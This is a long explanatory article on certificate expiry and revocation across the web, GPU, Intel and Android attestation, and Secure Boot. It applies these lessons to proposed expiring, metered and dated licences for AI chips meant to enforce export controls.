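Many operators have opposed shorter certificate lifetimes because they renew by hand. In 2019, when the CA/Browser Forum considered cutting the maximum lifetime from two years to one, Chris Bailey sent it the results of a customer survey. Of the 467 respondents who answered a question on automation, about 75% had no automation, and most customers surveyed opposed the cut. A Forum participant replied that accommodating unprepared organisations had harmed everyone's security for a decade (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC22*).

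Similar worries came up during the debate on the 47-day limit. In a February 2025 call, two members raised concerns about the cost of automation. Aaron Gable of Let's Encrypt answered that it is an up-front cost that saves staff time later (CA/Browser Forum). Some organisations also require approval for every change to their systems. Gable said Let's Encrypt had persuaded some of them to review changes to the renewal software instead of each certificate it installs.

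Zacharopoulos, writing for HARICA, supported limiting certificate lifetimes to 100 days but not to 47. He expected the number of certificates to grow eightfold and said CAs could not yet plan for that. The estimate is about right for a CA whose customers all use 398-day certificates, since 398/47 is about 8.5. It is too high for the web as a whole, because most certificates already last about 90 days and moving to 45 days would only double their number.

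His objection to the ten-day limit on reusing domain checks is stronger. He argued that a site can replace its certificate faster if the CA already has a valid check on file. During the July 2025 outage, Let's Encrypt restored service after about two and a half hours for subscribers with existing checks, while others waited up to five hours longer. Let's Encrypt plans to reuse checks for only seven hours, which will leave fewer sites with that advantage.

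Supporters of shorter lifetimes reply that frequent renewal makes the process more reliable. Wilson listed more stable renewal tools among the expected benefits of the 47-day limit, and Helme found that moving from 90-day to six-day certificates made no difference to his automated sites. The Chromecast failure supports their argument, because the owner of a ten-year certificate gets no practice in replacing it.

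Suppose someone changes a firewall the day after a successful renewal and accidentally blocks the next renewal. The table shows when the first attempt would fail and how long the site would then have to fix the problem before the certificate expires, if the site renews two thirds of the way through the certificate's lifetime, or halfway through for the 160-hour certificate.

| Lifetime | First failed renewal | Time left to fix it |
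|---|---|---|
| 398 days | About 264 days after the change | 133 days |
| 45 days | About 29 days after the change | 15 days |
| 160 hours | About 2 days after the change | 80 hours |

With a short lifetime, the person who changed the firewall probably still remembers doing it, but has less time to fix the problem. This is a good trade-off for a website with automatic renewal and someone who responds to alerts. It works much less well for a device that is switched off for months, because all its credentials may have expired by the time its owner turns it on.

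## How chips sold today handle revoked and expiring certificates

Data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), server processors and the secure hardware in phones also have certificates. Each device holds a private key, which the maker installed during manufacture or the device generated itself, and the maker vouches for that key with a certificate. The device can then sign an attestation, a report on its identity and firmware, and someone elsewhere can check that the report comes from genuine hardware.

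Suppose a hospital wants to analyse patient records on a GPU that it rents from a cloud company. Before sending any data, the hospital runs a program called a verifier, which requests an attestation and checks the chain of certificates from the GPU up to its maker. The verifier is the relying party, like the browser on the web, and the GPU corresponds to the website.

If the maker revokes the GPU's certificate, the hospital should refuse to send its records. But revocation changes nothing inside the GPU, which will still run any program its owner gives it, just as a web server keeps running after a CA revokes its certificate.

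### NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs

NVIDIA's attestation tools check a GPU as follows.

1. The verifier sends the GPU a random 32-byte nonce, which rules out a replay as it does in OCSP.
2. The GPU returns a signed report that contains the nonce and measurements (digital fingerprints) of the software it is running.
3. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate chain. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, the chain must contain exactly five certificates, and the check fails if it doesn't.
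4. The verifier asks NVIDIA's OCSP service whether any certificate in the chain has lost its validity. It can include a nonce in this request too.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of the driver and firmware.

NVIDIA also signs the reference values and can revoke the certificates for them, so it can reject a faulty driver without rejecting the GPU. If the certificate for the driver's reference values is revoked, the guide tells the user to switch to another driver version. If the GPU's own certificate is revoked, the guide recommends that the user stop using the GPU and replace it. The user can ignore this advice, since the guide describes no command that shuts down the GPU.

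NVIDIA's remote verification service returns an error and an empty set of results if it can't reach the OCSP service. It also returns an error if the OCSP answer is "unknown", which even Internet Explorer 11 accepted. The verifier therefore hard-fails, but the hospital still decides what to do about the error. The guide covers a Python toolkit that NVIDIA has deprecated in favour of a C++ one. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the same revocation checks for both, along with a warning for certificates on hold.

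The answers expire much sooner than most on the web. A sample in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, from September 2024, is valid for exactly one day, while those from the popular CAs that Ristić surveyed are valid for about a week. A verifier that respects that one-day limit would learn of a revocation within about a day of its publication.

This check depends on NVIDIA's servers. A customer can run the verifier on its own machines, but NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that this version still uses NVIDIA's OCSP service. Intel acknowledges that the local NVIDIA verifier offered by its own attestation service has the same limitation. On a network with no outside connection, the check would fail every time. NVIDIA sells such sites access to an on-premises service that stores OCSP data, according to its *Customer-Managed Attestation*. The C version of NVIDIA's toolkit can also store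 OCSP responses for a period the user sets (NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*). Both options reduce the risk of an outage, but a stored response can hide a recent revocation, as it can in a browser.

### Intel's separate rating for old firmware

Some Intel server processors can run a program (using SGX) or a whole virtual machine (using TDX) in a protected environment that other software on the server can't read. A customer verifies the environment by checking a signed report, called a "quote", whose signature can be traced to a certificate that Intel issued for that processor.

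Intel handles bad keys and old firmware separately. It publishes CRLs of revoked processor certificates to deal with bad keys. For firmware, it publishes signed data that lets a verifier rate the processor as up to date, out of date, or up to date but with a poor security configuration. The rating covers everything the protected environment depends on for its security, which Intel calls the trusted compute base (TCB).

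A rating suits a flaw that affects millions of processors at once. Revoking all their certificates would cut off every customer, including those who could fix the problem with an update. With a rating, the owner can install the update, fetch a certificate for the new firmware level and regain the better status.

Customers need time to install updates, and Intel has changed who decides how long they get. Under its older system, verifiers sent quotes to an Intel service, which applied the same grace period to everyone. Some software companies wanted a longer period, others a shorter one or none. Under the newer system, the relying party downloads Intel's verification data and applies its own policy, much as Rivest recommended in 1998.

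Intel normally releases updated verification data six to eight weeks after it discloses a flaw, and the data commonly expire after 30 days. Suppose Intel discloses a flaw on 1 March and releases the new data on 12 April. A cloud company that downloads the old data on 11 April can keep rating unpatched processors as up to date until 11 May, 71 days after the disclosure. If Intel takes eight weeks, this rises to 85 days. A stricter customer can instead request the new data as early as the day of the disclosure.

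Even the 30-day limit is optional. Intel's verification library reports when the data have expired but lets the calling program accept them anyway. This can keep a service running when Intel's servers are down, but the expiry date protects only relying parties that enforce it.

### Android's move away from factory keys

An Android phone can attest that a cryptographic key is inside its secure hardware and report the state in which the phone started. A bank's app, for example, can send the attestation to the bank's server for checking. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns developers not to check the attestation on the phone itself, because a compromised system could approve a false report.

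From Android 8.0, manufacturers had to install a "batch" attestation key from Google on each device. Phones in a batch share the key, so if someone extracts it from one phone, Google has to revoke it for all of them. Google first put CRL addresses in the certificates but found both CRLs and OCSP too inflexible. *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) announced a replacement, a single file that lists every attestation key with a problem and is kept at a fixed web address. Each entry marks a key as permanently revoked or temporarily suspended, and can include a reason such as a software flaw.

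A server downloads the whole file, so it avoids the privacy problem of OCSP. Google's instructions for storing the file specify how often servers should fetch a new copy.

Google looks for leaked keys by analysing attestations, searching social media and taking reports from researchers. It usually revokes them within several days of finding them, while web CAs have 24 hours to revoke a certificate whose key has been stolen. Google may wait longer if many people would be affected, or if it can securely give the phones new keys first. Revoking sooner can make apps stop trusting the phones of people who have done nothing wrong.

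Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, gave this as one of two main reasons for replacing factory attestation keys. Google wanted phones to be able to recover after a compromise. It also wanted to stop handing secret keys to manufacturers, since a factory could leak them. Under the new system, Remote Key Provisioning, a phone gets its attestation certificates over the internet:

1. The phone generates a permanent key pair. The private key never leaves its secure hardware.
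2. The manufacturer copies the public key in the factory and uploads it to Google.
3. Once the phone is online, it generates new attestation keys and signs a request for certificates with its permanent key.
4. Google checks the request and returns certificates that generally last up to two months.
5. The phone repeats the request when the certificates expire or it runs out of keys.

Each app gets a different attestation key, and Google splits the work between servers so that it can't link those keys to a particular phone.

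If Google learns that a version of the phone's software is compromised, it can stop issuing certificates to phones that run it. Their existing certificates expire within about two months. Once the owner installs a fix, the phone can get new ones, which a phone with a revoked factory key can't do. If Google still needs to revoke a key, it can now do so for a single device.

Bires expected the new system to be mandatory with Android 13, but Google's current documentation describes it as optional under Android 15. Only phones that launch with Android 16 must work without factory keys, so servers will have to check older phones' keys against the revocation list for years.

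The same split appeared when Google replaced its root key in 2026. Phones with remote provisioning began to receive certificates under the new root in February and were due to use it exclusively by 10 April. Phones with factory keys can't switch to the new root. The first certificate for the old root key expired in May 2026, but Google has issued others for the same key, the latest valid until 2042. It tells developers to check for the key itself.

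Android's developers have also written a rule for checking an attestation when the device doing the check is offline. Chan, in *Store certificate revocation status locally*, describes a change that lets it skip the revocation list in any of three cases:

- all the certificates in the chain start within the past 32 days;
- the phone's own certificate starts within the past 32 days, and all the others within the past 72;
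- the device has checked all the certificates in the past 30 days and found none revoked.

A device that is offline when someone requests an attestation also schedules a download of the list. This is soft-fail with a time limit, because an attacker who blocks the list gains only about a month.

### Secure Boot certificates that outlived their dates

In the systems above, a verifier elsewhere checks the chip's certificate, but with Secure Boot the device does the checking itself. When a PC starts, its firmware checks the signature on each piece of start-up software and blocks anything that isn't trusted. If the firmware also enforced expiry dates, an expired certificate could stop the PC from starting.

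The firmware keeps a list of trusted certificates and signatures (the DB) and a list of revoked ones (the DBX). Changing either list requires a key exchange key (KEK) that the firmware already accepts. Windows PCs have relied on the same Microsoft certificates since 2011. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) gives their expiry dates, all of which have now passed.

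| Certificate | End date | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | 24 June 2026 | Changes to the DB and DBX |
| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | 27 June 2026 | Other companies' boot software and the start-up code on add-in cards |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | 19 October 2026 | The Windows boot loader |

Five days after the last date, *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (Maldonado, 2026) reported that PCs without the replacement certificates still started but no longer received security fixes for the start-up process.

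Computers still start after their Secure Boot certificates expire because the firmware ignores the expiry dates. According to the Debian Wiki (2026), this is expected under the Secure Boot specification, although faulty firmware might behave differently. The code's developers deliberately turned off the date check because firmware has no reliable clock that early in start-up, according to a note in source code hosted by the QEMU project.

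Ward (2017), in *pesign-bundled Red Hat Test Certificate and CA expired in 2013*, complained that a version of Linux came with expired test certificates for signing boot software. Peter Jones, the developer responsible, replied that the expiry made no difference because someone who attacks Secure Boot usually has full control of the operating system already and can change the clock. He added that firmware uses the same check for code on video cards and storage adapters, so if it enforced the dates, these cards would stop working when the owner restarted the machine after their certificates expired. Jones thought an expired test certificate was useful because it would expose any software that checked the date by mistake.

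Certificate expiry dates matter to the companies that sign software. Pratishtha (2025) told Microsoft's partners in *Signing with the new 2023 Microsoft UEFI certificates* that existing software would remain trusted but that signing with the 2011 certificate would end in June 2026. Red Hat (2026) likewise told its customers that the expiry affected only the signing of new software.

Suppose someone finds a serious flaw in the Windows boot loader in January 2027. Microsoft signs a corrected version with a 2023 certificate and issues a DBX update that blocks the flawed one. A PC with the new certificates accepts both, but a PC with only the 2011 certificates can use neither and continues to start with the vulnerable version. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) confirms that such a PC misses new revocation lists and boot software, while ordinary Windows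 updates continue. Expiry therefore weakens revocation on these PCs without making them reject any software they previously accepted.

PCs that miss the deadline don't appear to lose access to these fixes permanently, though Windows Latest's *Microsoft conducted an AMA about Secure Boot* (2026) warned that they would. Arden White of Microsoft said in March that moving to the new certificates should still work after the old KEK expired, because the update that adds them had already been signed with the old key. Firmware that ignores dates will accept that update late. But Windows Latest also reported that later versions of Windows won't install on PCs without the new certificates, so their owners can't put off the update forever.

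Microsoft left little time for the changeover. The Debian Wiki's rule of thumb is to begin replacing a certificate halfway through its life, which for a 15-year certificate from June 2011 would have been the end of 2018. Microsoft created the new certificates in 2023 and began signing other companies' software with them on 20 October 2025, 250 days before the old certificate expired and with less than 5% of its lifetime left. Older computers may be difficult to move to the new certificates if their makers no longer supply firmware updates.

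### Which of the web's lessons apply to chips

Langley's case against online revocation checks assumed that the attacker controls the browser's connection. An attacker often doesn't control a remote verifier's connection. If the hospital runs its verifier in its own building, a dishonest cloud company can tamper with the GPU's connection but not with the hospital's connection to NVIDIA, so the hospital will learn that the certificate is revoked. If the hospital runs the verifier in the cloud company's data centre, the company can block the check, and the hospital is safe only if the verifier hard-fails.

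Hard-fail is also easier to tolerate here than in a browser, because a hospital can wait an hour before sending its records, and an engineer can investigate the error.

Short-lived certificates work for devices that can get online and have a lasting credential for requesting new ones. An Android phone left in a drawer for six months has no current attestation certificates, but it can use its permanent key to request more. The reset Chromecasts had no comparable way to get new certificates. ACME, the web's own renewal system, can also supply small devices. In *Atlas* (Goutam, Chowdhury and Rahmati, 2026), manufacturers' cloud services obtained certificates through ACME and passed them on to inexpensive connected devices, in less than six seconds each. The design covers a device's identity but not the condition of its firmware.

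Short lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen attestation key but not from a stolen permanent key. Much like someone who steals a website's ACME account key, a thief who extracted the permanent key could request new certificates as the phone does, until Google refused to issue more.

Revocation checks can compromise privacy for chips too, since a query to NVIDIA's OCSP service can reveal which GPU someone is about to use, and perhaps who they are. Downloading a complete revocation list like Google's avoids this. If such a list grew large, the compressed revocation filters that browsers use could reduce its size.

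Expiry dates work for chip certificates only if the relying party chooses to enforce them and has a clock it can trust. A hospital's server has such a clock, but firmware that is just starting up does not.

A company that trains AI models on its own GPUs, for its own use, never has to show an attestation to a customer, so it could keep training even if NVIDIA revoked the certificates of all those GPUs. Revocation would affect the company only if it wanted to rent out the chips or use another service that requires a valid attestation. A chipmaker could stop the computation itself only if the chip checked for permission and refused to work without it.

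## How expiring licences for AI chips would work

Several proposals describe offline licensing, in which an AI chip would work only while it held a signed licence that it had not used up. A licence authority (a regulator, the manufacturer or a group of governments) would decide whether to sign the next one. "Offline" means that the chip needs no network connection, because its owner can collect the licences and load them from a storage drive.

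### What the licences are for

The first aim is to enforce export controls. The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has little control over a chip once a buyer elsewhere passes it on. In the talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (2025), US congressman Bill Foster described a data centre in Singapore that NVIDIA inspected and found in order, then found empty within a couple of weeks. With offline licensing, whoever received those chips would soon need new licences, which the authority could refuse to sign.

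The second aim is to let a regulator withdraw permission from many chips at once. The regulator could do this by delaying new licences if an AI system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities.

The authority can't reliably send an "off" command to a missing chip in an unknown, shielded location with no internet connection, as Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Browsers had the same difficulty with revocation notices. With an expiring licence, blocking messages to the chip also blocks renewals, so the chip stops when its current licence runs out.

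Two reports published in January 2024 set out the idea. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless the chip had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. They estimated that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough.

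The other report, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, divided a licensing scheme into three parts: the licences, the meters that track use, and the "throttling actions" that limit the chip when it has no valid licence. A throttled chip could still run slowly. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), RAND described GPUs that fall back to 1% of normal performance. At that speed, 10,000 smuggled chips would do the work of 100 unthrottled ones.

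### Petrie's firmware design

The CNAS and RAND reports covered many mechanisms but left the details of licensing open. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) sets out the details of the simplest version, which a chipmaker could add to existing chips with a firmware update.

Each licence is a small file with three fields: the number of clock cycles it allows, the ID of the chip it is for, and the licence's own ID. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's work. The authority signs the file with its private key.

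1. When it starts, it verifies its own firmware and looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks the signature with the authority's public key, which is part of the firmware. This rules out forged licences.
3. It checks that the device ID in the licence matches its own, so that an owner can't use one licence on thousands of chips.
4. It checks that the licence ID is higher than that of any licence it has used before, so that nobody can use a licence twice. It also rejects absurd allowances, such as negative ones.
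5. It records the licence ID in protected memory and adds the permitted cycles to its meter.
6. It works normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

Suppose a chip has used licences up to number 41. It accepts number 42 and rejects a second copy of 41. If the owner loads 43 before 42, the chip will never accept 42, because its record of the highest number used never goes down.

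Petrie thought a regulator should decide who gets licences, because a chipmaker might hesitate to refuse its own customers. The chipmaker could still deliver the files from its existing servers. To limit the damage from a stolen key, the design could require signatures from several regulators, or from two thirds of an approved group. Foster suggested a similar rule in which any four of six countries could issue a licence.

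Even if the authority's key is split, the chipmaker still has power over the scheme because it signs the firmware, which contains both the licence check and the authority's public key. Anyone who obtained the chipmaker's signing key could sign a version that skips the licence check, so that key needs as much protection as the authority's.

### How long a licence of 10¹⁵ cycles lasts

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. How long that lasts depends on the chip's speed. If the clock runs at 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second (an assumed figure), the licence lasts

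10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 163 hours,

or about 6.8 days of running. This is almost the same as Let's Encrypt's 160-hour certificate. At half the clock speed, the licence would last twice as long but allow the same amount of work.

In Petrie's minimal design, a chip loses whatever is left of its current licence when it is switched off. To save the remaining time, the chip would need memory that it could rewrite but its owner could not, and the design does not include any. An owner who shuts a chip down after one day therefore loses the other 5.8 days of its licence.

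The same rule helps against theft. A thief has to unplug a chip to take it away, which cancels its current licence. The stolen chip won't work unless the thief also has unused licence files for it. A smuggler who cooperates with the registered owner is harder to stop, because the owner can keep applying for licences as if the chips had never moved. The authority has to find out that they are missing, for instance through surprise inspections. Licensing shortens the exposure window by removing the delay in delivering a revocation to the chip, but somebody still has to notice the problem.

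### Limits on use and limits in time

A web certificate expires on a set date whether or not anyone uses it, but Petrie's licence expires only as the chip uses cycles. A chip that is switched off uses none, so its owner can save unused licences for as long as they like.

Suppose a company gets one licence a week for a chip that it runs half the time. Over a year it receives 52 licences and uses about 27. If the authority then stops signing, the company can run the chip on the other 25 for

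25 × 6.8 days = 170 days.

The authority thought it was granting permission a week at a time, but its refusal has no effect until the chip has run continuously for almost six months.

One remedy is for the authority to require proof of use before it issues more licences, in the form of a signed attestation from the chip that it has used the earlier ones. The authority could then limit each owner to one or two spares. It would probably have to allow some, because a chip without a spare halts as soon as its current licence runs out. Like the renewal margin of a certificate, each spare lets the owner run the chip for a further 6.8 days, whether the authority is having trouble issuing licences or is refusing to sign any more.

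The other remedy is an expiry date. In Foster's version, the owner renews a licence every six months, and the chip compares the date with a trusted timer each time it starts. Owners gain nothing by saving licences, because they all expire on schedule. But a dated licence stays valid when the chip is unplugged, so someone who steals a chip the day after its renewal can use it for nearly six months. If owners renew on the last day, a thief would have three months on average. The chip also has to check the date while it is running, because otherwise an owner could keep using it after the licence expires by never restarting it.

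A licence can have both limits. *Resourced Authority*, a 2026 paper on governing AI agents, describes one that combines a compute budget with an expiry date (*Resourced Authority* (2026)). If a licence allows C cycles on a chip that runs at f cycles a second, and its expiry date is D seconds away, the chip can run for at most

min(C/f, D).

A licence for 10¹⁵ cycles that expires in two weeks would let the chip run for 6.8 days at any point in those two weeks. Licences still unused after the two weeks would no longer work.

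### The hardware a chip would need

Enforcing a licence is harder than most chip security problems because an owner who wants to avoid the limits has the chip in their own building. Existing security features mainly protect the owner's data from outsiders. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that the user may be the attacker, so engineers would need to retest familiar components before relying on them. The paper came from an August 2024 workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers.

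The table lists the main requirements.

| Component | What it is for | Position on current chips |
|---|---|---|
| Verified firmware | Stops the owner from loading firmware without the licence check | NVIDIA's H100 has it, according to its product brief |
| Rollback protection | Stops the owner from going back to older firmware that did not require a licence | The H100 has it |
| Protected memory | Keeps the device ID and the record of used licences when the power is off | The H100 must have some, but the spare space is unknown |
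| Counter that can only rise | Shows which licences the chip has used | Possible with one-way fuses |
| Secure meter | Measures use in a way the owner can't reset | Chips already count many operations, but users can reset the counters |
| Trusted clock | Enforces expiry dates | Foster says NVIDIA's GPU modules contain a trusted timer |
| Battery | Keeps the clock and any tamper sensors working when the power is off | A subject for research |

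Petrie inferred from NVIDIA's product brief that the H100, an AI chip widely used in data centres, has the features that matter most. Rollback protection works by storing the lowest firmware version the chip will accept, so the chip must have some memory that its owner can't easily change.

That memory is often made of fuses, which the chip can burn but never restore. A row of fuses makes a simple counter: the chip burns one for each licence it uses, and nobody can turn the count back. The drawback is that they run out. Petrie guessed that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If it has 100 and has to last five years, each licence must cover at least

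1,826 days ÷ 100 ≈ 18.3 days.

At 1.7 GHz that is about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles, almost three times Petrie's example. A chip running continuously on 10¹⁵-cycle licences would need 268 bits to last five years.

Restarts make the shortage worse, because the chip loses its current licence when the power goes off and every start uses another fuse. With 100 bits, a chip that restarts more than once every 18 days on average will run out within five years, however much use each licence allows. New chips can avoid this by including more fuses. For a later design, Petrie calculated that 2,000 bits would be enough for daily licences over five years.

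Dated licences need a clock that the owner can't slow down or reset. Wrong clocks already cause trouble on the web and in PC firmware. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a counter that ticks at a steady rate and corrects for changes in temperature and pressure. They propose sealing a battery in the chip's enclosure to keep the counter running through restarts, shipping and storage. They also suggest that a complete loss of power could trigger the same response as tampering. A chip might then disable itself because an honest owner's battery failed.

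A firmware update can't protect a chip from someone who physically alters it. Petrie accepted this limitation, arguing that such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. CNAS recommended improving the hardware in stages. At first, tampering would leave visible evidence, which is enough if inspectors visit occasionally. Later chips could aim to prevent tampering altogether, making inspections less important.

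Chips that customers already own pose a separate problem, because someone has to install the update. Petrie suggested that governments could require installation, or make it a condition of buying more chips or keeping the warranty. The owner would then use attestation to show that the chip had the new firmware and could no longer go back to the old version.

### Asking for approval at every start

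A chip with no suitable memory for recording used licences could request a new licence each time it starts. It would generate a nonce, as an OCSP client can, and the owner would pass it to the authority. The authority would sign a licence valid only for that nonce. Old licences would not work after a restart because the chip would have a new nonce, so the chip would not need to record which ones it had used.

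Petrie's 2025 design builds licence checks into the chip itself. Thousands of small "security blocks" are spread across the chip, and each controls some simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. Each block has a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip is switched on, rises when the block verifies a licence, and falls with each operation. If the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip, and the chip's results become useless. To run the chip without permission, someone would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

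The blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The communication is more demanding. In one of Petrie's calculations, a million chips have 1,000 blocks each, and every block needs two licences a day. That is two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second, compared with the roughly 700 OCSP answers a second that the large CA in Schanck's example would need to sign.

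If a data centre with 100,000 chips lost power, every chip's allowance would return to zero and all of them would need new licences at once. Petrie estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kB of nonces, so the owner would have to pass roughly 1 GB to the authority and wait for the signed replies before the chips could do any work. Some data centres keep their machines off the internet for security, and their owners may not like sending out even that much data, since it could conceal leaked data. Petrie therefore suggests making licences last for days and having emergency ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or storage devices carried by hand.

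The table compares the three kinds of licence.

| Kind of licence | What ends it | Can the owner save it for later? | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered | The chip uses up its cycles or loses power | Yes, unless the authority requires proof of use | A lasting record of used licences |
| Dated | The date passes | Only until the date | A trusted clock |
| Approved at each start | The chip uses up its allowance or loses power | Only while the chip stays on | A quick reply from the authority |

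### What remains undecided

O'Gara and colleagues list what the chip should measure as an open question. Petrie chose clock cycles because every chip can count them and they closely track running time. Chips also tend to have several clocks, and comparing them could reveal tampering. But a cycle count doesn't show whether a chip was training an AI model or forecasting the weather. RAND's alternatives include arithmetic operations, energy, memory traffic and the data that chips exchange with each other. A limit on data exchanged between chips would mainly affect work spread over many chips, such as large training runs. Measuring several things would make cheating harder, but each meter would need its own protection.

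The less each licence allows a chip to do, the more often the authority can refuse renewal, but the more renewals the owner has to handle. A cluster of 100,000 chips running continuously would use about 14,700 of Petrie's example licences a day, or about 5,500 if each lasted 18.3 days. Software could handle most of this work, but small failure rates add up, as they did with OCSP. If one renewal in 1,000 failed (an illustrative figure), a cluster using Petrie's licences would lose about 15 chips a day until someone fixed them. O'Gara and colleagues similarly warn that false tamper alarms could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips even if they were rare on any one chip.

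Secure boot was designed to check firmware, and it is also unclear whether it is strong enough to protect a licensing system. Nor is it clear whether owners could get around the throttling on current chips. Who should issue the licences is mostly a political question, but O'Gara and colleagues think engineers can help by designing systems in which several parties have to agree. Any such system would also need well-protected backups of its keys. Petrie warns that if someone destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would stop for good.

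### Commercial precedents and the lack of a prototype

Companies already use licences to control what customers can do with their hardware. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a processor. RAND saw it as similar to offline licensing and called it commercially viable. Petrie compares the firmware design with the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA added to some graphics cards in 2021. A licence check should be simpler than those limits, because it doesn't have to detect a particular kind of work.

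These precedents show that a chipmaker can build this kind of lock and sell chips that have it. They provide little evidence about whether the lock would hold against smugglers or governments, who would have more to gain from breaking it than someone who cheats Intel On Demand for a few extra functions. Defeating offline licensing would give them the use of an AI chip that the law would otherwise keep from them.

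In 2024, Petrie estimated that a chipmaker could produce a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. In a survey dated April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and classed both hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licences as ideas that lack working prototypes. Ansari was more optimistic about licensing built on the security features that chips already have, and expected it to need engineering work but no fundamental research. The survey also cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If chipmakers began in January 2027, enough chips would be in use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

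*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements, three of which include firmware-based offline licensing. Koopmanschap and Barten see such licensing as a way to reduce the need for inspectors at data centres.

The US Congress has concentrated on finding smuggled chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 with Foster as a co-sponsor, would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing whether they had been diverted. Foster said at the time that the bill ordered a study of time-limited licences but did not require them. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose between methods such as periodic audits and location signals (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). A licence authority could use such methods to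 identify missing chips, but they would not stop those chips from working.

The industry disagrees about whether even tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster later said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In mid-November Congress was considering adding the act and two other chip bills to its annual defence bill. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip measures for that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

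## Whether AI chip governance should use expiry, revocation or both

Tracking can show that an AI chip has gone missing, but only a mechanism inside the chip can stop it from working. Chips would need both revocation and expiry, as the web does, but would have to rely more on expiry.

A browser's user wants to know when a CA has revoked a certificate, and an attacker has to keep that information from them. The holder of a diverted AI chip, by contrast, doesn't want to receive a revocation order, and can block orders indefinitely because a data centre can train a model without an internet connection. It is therefore easy to keep a diverted chip running if it works until a revocation order arrives, but not if it needs a current licence.

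### Four ways to withdraw permission

Suppose the authority wants to stop a chip whose holder keeps it offline. It could have chosen any of four designs when the chip was made:

- **A revocation list with soft-fail.** The chip refuses to work if its ID is on the latest list it has, but works if it has no list or only an old one.
- **A list that must be fresh.** The chip works only while it holds an unexpired list that does not include it.
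- **A dated licence.** The chip works until the date on its licence.
- **A metered licence.** The chip works until it has used up the clock cycles on its licence, as in Petrie's firmware design.

In the table, D is the number of days a list or dated licence is valid, and M is the running time a metered licence allows.

| Design | Longest use after the authority's decision | If the chip stays offline | Need for a clock | If the authority is down |
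|---|---|---|---|---|
| List with soft-fail | No limit | It keeps working | None | Chips keep working |
| List that must be fresh | D days | It stops within D days | Must be reliable | All chips stop within D days |
| Dated licence | D days | It stops within D days | Must be reliable | All chips stop within D days |
| Metered licence | M of running time, plus any spares | It stops after that much use | None, but needs a secure meter | Busy chips stop first, and idle ones lose nothing |

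The soft-fail list is the only design that causes no harm when the authority is down, but it is also the only one a smuggler can defeat without taking any action. It could still help with owners who cooperate, though they would probably switch off their chips without a list if the authority asked.

All four designs also assume that the holder can't remove the check. CNAS distinguishes between chip holders who are minimally, covertly or openly hostile. A licence is likely to be less effective against a government that has openly seized a data centre than against a company that secretly breaks the rules, because the government doesn't have to worry about inspectors finding signs of tampering.

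### Why a fresh list and a dated licence are almost the same

Suppose the authority signs a new revocation list every day, and each list is valid for 30 days. On 1 March a chip loads that day's list, which does not include the chip. On 2 March the authority learns that someone has diverted the chip and adds it to the next list. The holder keeps the old list, so the chip runs until that list expires on 31 March.

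Now suppose the chip has a 30-day licence signed on 1 March. On 2 March the authority decides not to sign another, and the chip again stops on 31 March. Adding the chip to the list in the first case achieved no more than refusing to renew a licence, because the chip stopped only when the list expired.

The two designs become even more alike if the authority signs a separate statement for each chip. A statement that chip 123 is not revoked, valid until 31 March, is in effect a licence that expires on 31 March. A Must-Staple certificate resembles a short-lived certificate for the same reason.

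Expiring licences and revocation lists still differ before anyone notices that a chip has been diverted. Anyone can download a public revocation list, so a thief can keep supplying a stolen chip with fresh lists until the owner reports it missing. A licence requires an application, which the thief can't make without access to the owner's account. The authority can also ask for evidence at each renewal, such as proof of the chip's location. A smuggler working with the registered owner could apply as usual, but would have to fake that evidence.

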